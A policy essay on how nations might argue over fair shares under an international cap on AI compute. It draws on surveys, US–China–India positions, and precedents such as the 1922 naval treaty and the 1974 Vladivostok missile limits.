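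Historical-responsibility claims would probably be no more persuasive. *America's AI Action Plan* urges the country to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". On this view, past investment entitles the investor to the results, and the countries that copied them are the ones in debt. Adding up past American spending more carefully won't persuade anyone who believes this.

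American voters care less than their government does about leading the world in AI. In July 2026, about four in ten told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, while 22 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all. RAND found stronger support for leadership in a survey of 2,000 Americans. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. Pollsters get different answers partly because only some of them mention what the country might give up to lead. None of these questions was about how to share compute between countries, and a voter who would accept a slower pace for safety might still object to giving India a larger allotment than the United States.

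Even Americans who want to slow AI development want to stay ahead of China. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei thinks American companies can slow only as far as their lead over China allows. He considers a broad limit on the pace of AI much harder to agree on than a ban on particular dangerous uses, because each side would gain so much by cheating. He would want either strong verification or a deal so limited that cheating would bring no decisive military advantage. Any rule that gives China a larger share of compute reduces the lead that makes a slowdown acceptable to people like Amodei.

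Appeals to American interests are more likely to succeed. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons for a leading country to share AI with others. Its partners might help enforce export controls or accept its safety standards, and its companies would gain customers. One stated aim of *America's AI Action Plan* is to turn the American lead into "an enduring global alliance". American officials would therefore respond better to an Indian negotiator who asked for access as a partner than to one who claimed it as a debt, though both might get the same chips.

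She might also get older chips. In November 2026, Trump suggested that the United States could sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

### Beijing

Whenever anyone proposed a freeze, a Chinese diplomat could mention that Americans have about 29 times as much AI compute per person as people in China. It would be harder for the diplomat to ask for the quota that this per-capita argument implies.

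Equal shares under a frozen total would give China hardly more compute than ChinaTalk estimates it already had in April 2026, counting rented and smuggled chips. China would mainly gain a more secure supply and the right to buy openly. In return, it would have to accept a fixed ceiling and allow foreign inspectors into its data centres to verify compliance.

The same rule would give India the most compute rights of any country, slightly more than China, and the two countries fought over their disputed border as recently as 2020. China would also be open to its own argument. If it called the American lead unjust, Kenya could make the same complaint about China's lead. China has about two and a half times as much compute per person as the average for everyone outside the United States and China, and that average includes rich countries such as Japan and Germany.

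Export controls are a more urgent concern for Beijing. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". Chinese diplomats can ask Washington to lift those controls without a theory of fair shares. If Chinese leaders expect their factories to catch up, they also have little reason to accept a quota now. The per-capita argument is therefore mainly useful to them for refusing limits proposed by others.

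### Other developing countries

In the climate talks, developing countries could support China's exemption without giving up any allowance of their own. But under a cap on total compute, a larger allotment for China leaves less for everyone else, so developing countries would have to ask what they would gain by supporting China's claim.

Suppose negotiators have 1.2 million H100-equivalents to hand out, which is roughly the difference between China's equal share and the compute located in China, according to Epoch AI's data. If China gets them, Africans benefit only to the extent that Chinese companies publish better models or rent out machines cheaply. If African countries get them, the chips can produce about 40 simple answers a day for every person on the continent.

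Chinese headroom still has some value for other countries. At a summit of the BRICS countries in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the group, according to The Daily Jagran. People could keep using any open models they had downloaded even if Beijing later changed its policy, but China could withdraw access to the cloud platform. Most poor countries lack the means to run models more than they lack the models themselves, so they would probably gain more from their own access to compute.

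India is unlikely to campaign for Chinese headroom. On 15 November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. It also has some bargaining power of its own. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes India as the largest open market for technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market, and suggests that it could demand both access to frontier systems and the means to build its own.

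Wiaterek and Snoeij are much less hopeful about benefits that the United States or China might hand out. Poor countries, for example, have often supplied genetic material for medical research but usually got little of what companies made from it, despite several international agreements. They expect sharing in AI to go the same way and strengthen the two leaders, unless other countries organise to prevent it.

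### What do people think is fair?

No published survey seems to have asked people how to divide compute among countries. The closest is the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, which asked 1,041 people in 64 countries about sharing the wealth that AI creates. When asked why it should be shared, 46 per cent chose AI's basis in shared human knowledge, 32 per cent chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13 per cent chose payment for personal data that companies had used without consent.

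The most popular reason treats AI as a common inheritance, which is closer to the case for equal shares than to the case for historical responsibility. But when respondents had to choose where an AI fund should start, 64 per cent put need ahead of both equality and blame, choosing the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty. 67 per cent wanted the money to go straight to people, while 9 per cent preferred government grants or better public services. A national compute quota would go to governments, which 56 per cent of respondents distrusted.

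These results overstate support for any sharing scheme. The participants were internet users recruited through a survey platform, two-thirds were under 35, and nobody asked them to give anything up. People who already have a machine to share can answer differently. *Exploring fair access to quantum computing* (2026) reports researchers' views on who should benefit from a quantum computer built with European Union money. More than 95 per cent considered public benefits within the EU important, but more than half thought the machine's potential to help reduce global inequality had little relevance. Their usual reason was that EU taxpayers had paid for it.

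In a larger survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Public support for international rules is therefore lowest in the two countries with the most compute to limit.

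### Warships and missiles

American and Chinese officials would probably treat a compute cap as arms control and look for precedents in past arms agreements rather than in the climate talks. Arms negotiators have usually allocated weapons in proportion to existing strength or equally between rivals, and two of their agreements show how each method can fail.

At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, the great naval powers agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, based the ratio on the fleets each country already had or was building, so it was a form of grandfathering.

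Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. By this reckoning, Japan could defend itself at 70 per cent, when the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of its own, but not at 60 per cent, when it would be 1.67 times the size.

Japan accepted 60 per cent because its navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, knew that the much richer United States would win a building race. In return, the Americans and British promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. Japan also kept a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, that Hughes had wanted it to scrap.

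Nobody suggested dividing the tonnage by population. The home populations were roughly 106 million in the United States, 45 million in Britain and 56 million in Japan, so that rule would have raised Japan's share of the three countries' total from 23 per cent to 27 and cut Britain's from 38 per cent to 22. The British would have answered that they had an empire to defend. Japanese officers wanted security and equal status, and could argue for both without referring to population.

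Many of them never accepted the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and then demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain. Both countries refused, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The ratio was hardly the only cause, since Japan had already seized Manchuria and the military was taking control of Japanese politics. But it gave the treaty's opponents a grievance that anyone could understand. The unequal limits had held for more than a decade, while Japan's leaders believed they would lose an open race and were getting something in return for their restraint.

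Freezing AI compute at present levels would be far more unequal than the 1922 naval treaty. If the American share is 5, China's would be about 0.7, whereas Japan got 3. China can also reasonably hope to do better in a race than Japan could in 1922, so it would presumably want much more than the promise about bases that Japan received.

In the second agreement, signed in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. This left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The Americans had more bombers, and many of their missiles could carry several warheads, so they were not behind overall. Still, Senator Henry Jackson persuaded the Senate to demand that any future treaty give the United States limits no lower than the Soviet ones.

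President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed in Vladivostok in November 1974 that each country could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. These equal limits were close to what the two sides already had, so neither had to give up much. They became the basis for a 1979 treaty, which the Senate never approved.

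The senators would not accept a lower number on paper, even though their country was ahead by other measures. Under a population rule for compute, their successors would have to accept both a lower number and an actual loss of power. Parity was also easier to agree on because only two countries had to be satisfied. Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons, but the Vladivostok ceilings did not cover them. A deal between Washington and Beijing could easily leave out India in the same way.

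### Five things a country could ask for

A government that thinks a compute cap unfair could ask for several different remedies.

| Claim | Who gains most | Effect on the danger | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population quotas | India and Africa | More countries can train frontier models | None in arms control |
| A delay for countries below a threshold | Poor countries, or China if the threshold is high | Small if only inference is exempt | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
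| Room to grow | China | The total rises and the leaders draw level | The EU's division of its Kyoto target, 1998 |
| Equal national ceilings | China | Depends on how high the ceiling is | Vladivostok, 1974 |
| Access to inference in exchange for limits on training | Countries without frontier developers | Fewer countries train frontier models | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |

Population quotas spread the same total compute over more countries. If the danger comes from frontier training, this could make things worse, because India's equal per-capita share would be more than enough to train a frontier model. With a separate compute limit on each training run, the quotas would only divide the benefits.

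The effect of **a delay below a threshold** depends on where the threshold is set. The Montreal threshold for CFCs was about a quarter of average American use. A quarter of American compute per person is about 8,900 H100-equivalents per million people, and China has 1,200. China would therefore be exempt until it reached 12.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the United States has now, and Washington would never agree to that.

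A threshold of 500 per million would exclude China and still let India build up to 725,000. That many could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in just over three days, so the exemption would have to cover inference alone, because a single dangerous model could do far more damage than a poor country's extra CFCs did to the ozone layer. Foreign companies might also move their data centres to exempt countries, as Chinese companies have moved to Malaysia, unless the treaty counted compute by user or owner as well as by location.

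Claims for **room to grow** have succeeded among countries with close ties. In 1998 the European Union's members divided their joint Kyoto cut of 8 per cent so that Portugal could emit 27 per cent more than in 1990 while Germany emitted 21 per cent less. The total still fell because richer countries cut more, and the members already shared a market and a court.

For compute, the American counterpart of Germany's cut would be a freeze or a reduction. If the United States froze its compute and China's grew by 50 per cent a year, China would catch up in about five years. By then the world total would have risen by about 60 per cent, even if no other country added any. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which a narrower gap makes the country behind more likely to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. China is already racing, so this concern applies more to countries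 such as India. But the leader may also take more risks if it sees its lead shrinking, and many advocates of a cap want to reduce that danger.

**Equal national ceilings** would appeal to China, which demands equal rules, and an American senator could defend them as parity. The difficulty is where to set them. If each of the two countries could have 7 million H100-equivalents, their combined total would stay the same, but the United States would have to give up 43 per cent of its compute while China could quadruple its own. If negotiators followed the Vladivostok accord and set the ceiling near the higher side's present level, the United States would give up nothing and China could grow sevenfold. Such a cap would do little for safety until both countries came close to it. India would get a right it could not use for years, though Indian politicians could not call it second-class.

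### Access in exchange for limits

The fifth claim is for the use of AI instead of a share in training. Countries would agree not to train very large models, and the leaders in AI would guarantee them access in return. The idea goes back to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the United States could offer a similar bargain on AI to countries that commit to safe development and agree not to spread high-risk models.

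Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes hardware as the reward. An international agency would monitor compliance with safety rules and promote access to AI, and only countries that complied with its safeguards could import state-of-the-art chips. Members would control this reward themselves, but they could also use the chips for forbidden training, so inspectors would have to monitor how the chips were used. In the nuclear case, India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

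Leaders could instead keep the chips and guarantee people a set number of AI answers. Ten simple answers a day for everyone in Africa would take about 290,000 H100s, less than 2 per cent of the world's AI compute, which is small enough for even a selfish government to consider. If the guarantee were instead one demanding task a week for each person, at a thousand times the compute of a simple answer, it would take about 4.1 million H100s, or 24 per cent of the world total. Because the amount depends so much on the task, a treaty that promised "access" without defining it would settle very little.

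Selling or giving away a model's answers is safer than exporting reactors, because the supplier keeps the model. To prevent distillation, though, the supplier would have to watch for anyone collecting answers in bulk, and it could use that monitoring as an excuse to spy on its users.

For recipient countries, the main weakness of a promise to share benefits is that the supplier can stop. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around shared benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if a leading state withdrew them. A sensible delegate would therefore ask for some data centres in her own country and copies of models that run without the supplier's permission. Either would make it harder for the supplier to break its promise, but would also make the limits on training harder to enforce.

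It is also unclear how much the leaders would gain from such a bargain. Most African countries were not going to train a frontier model, so their promise not to would give the leaders little, except that it would keep others from training one on their territory. India and the UAE have a real choice about whether to train one, and they would want much more in return. China would gain some customers but no extra room under the compute limits, so the United States would still need a separate deal with it.

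Of the five claims, Washington could accept this one most easily, since it preserves the American lead and uses it as a source of influence. It also fits what most developing countries have asked for. It is hard to call this equity, though, because the amount each country gets would depend on what the leading countries thought its cooperation was worth.

### Are they only bargaining positions?

A sceptic would say that none of these claims need be taken at face value. In the climate surveys, respondents mostly favoured the rules that cost their own side least. China stressed unequal duties in climate talks when it was a poor country, and asks for equal rules on AI now that it is a leader in the field. If negotiations over compute ever began, each government would presumably pick the measure that suited it, and the others would ignore its philosophical arguments and try to find out what it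 would accept.

The Americans did this in 1921. Their codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew that Tokyo would accept 60 per cent if it had to, so Hughes could safely refuse 70. But the other side still had to offer Japan something for its signature. Japan got the promise about Pacific bases and kept its battleship, and at a further conference in London in 1930 it won 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines.

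India did better still by refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it called discriminatory. It built nuclear weapons, and in 2008, forty years after the treaty opened for signature, the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to let it buy civilian reactors and fuel anyway. They did not accept India's argument, and the treaty did not change. The United States had pushed for the exception largely because it wanted India as a partner. The charge of discrimination gave Indian governments a reason to hold out, but they also needed a powerful country to want something from them.

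A claim also limits the government that makes it. After the Senate demanded equal ceilings, American negotiators could not easily accept less, and they could tell the Soviets so. If China asked for compute in proportion to population, India could cite that request against it for decades. That may be one reason Beijing has preferred to talk about injustice in general terms.

Several countries could use equity claims about compute to improve their terms. China makes chips and controls rare earths that other countries need, India has a huge market, and Malaysia has sites where companies want to build. Chad has a stronger claim based on need than any of them, but almost nothing to withhold. Its best chance is probably to join a larger group that refuses to sign until the poorest members get their guarantee, as the Africa Group tried to do at Kyoto when it backed China and India on emissions trading.
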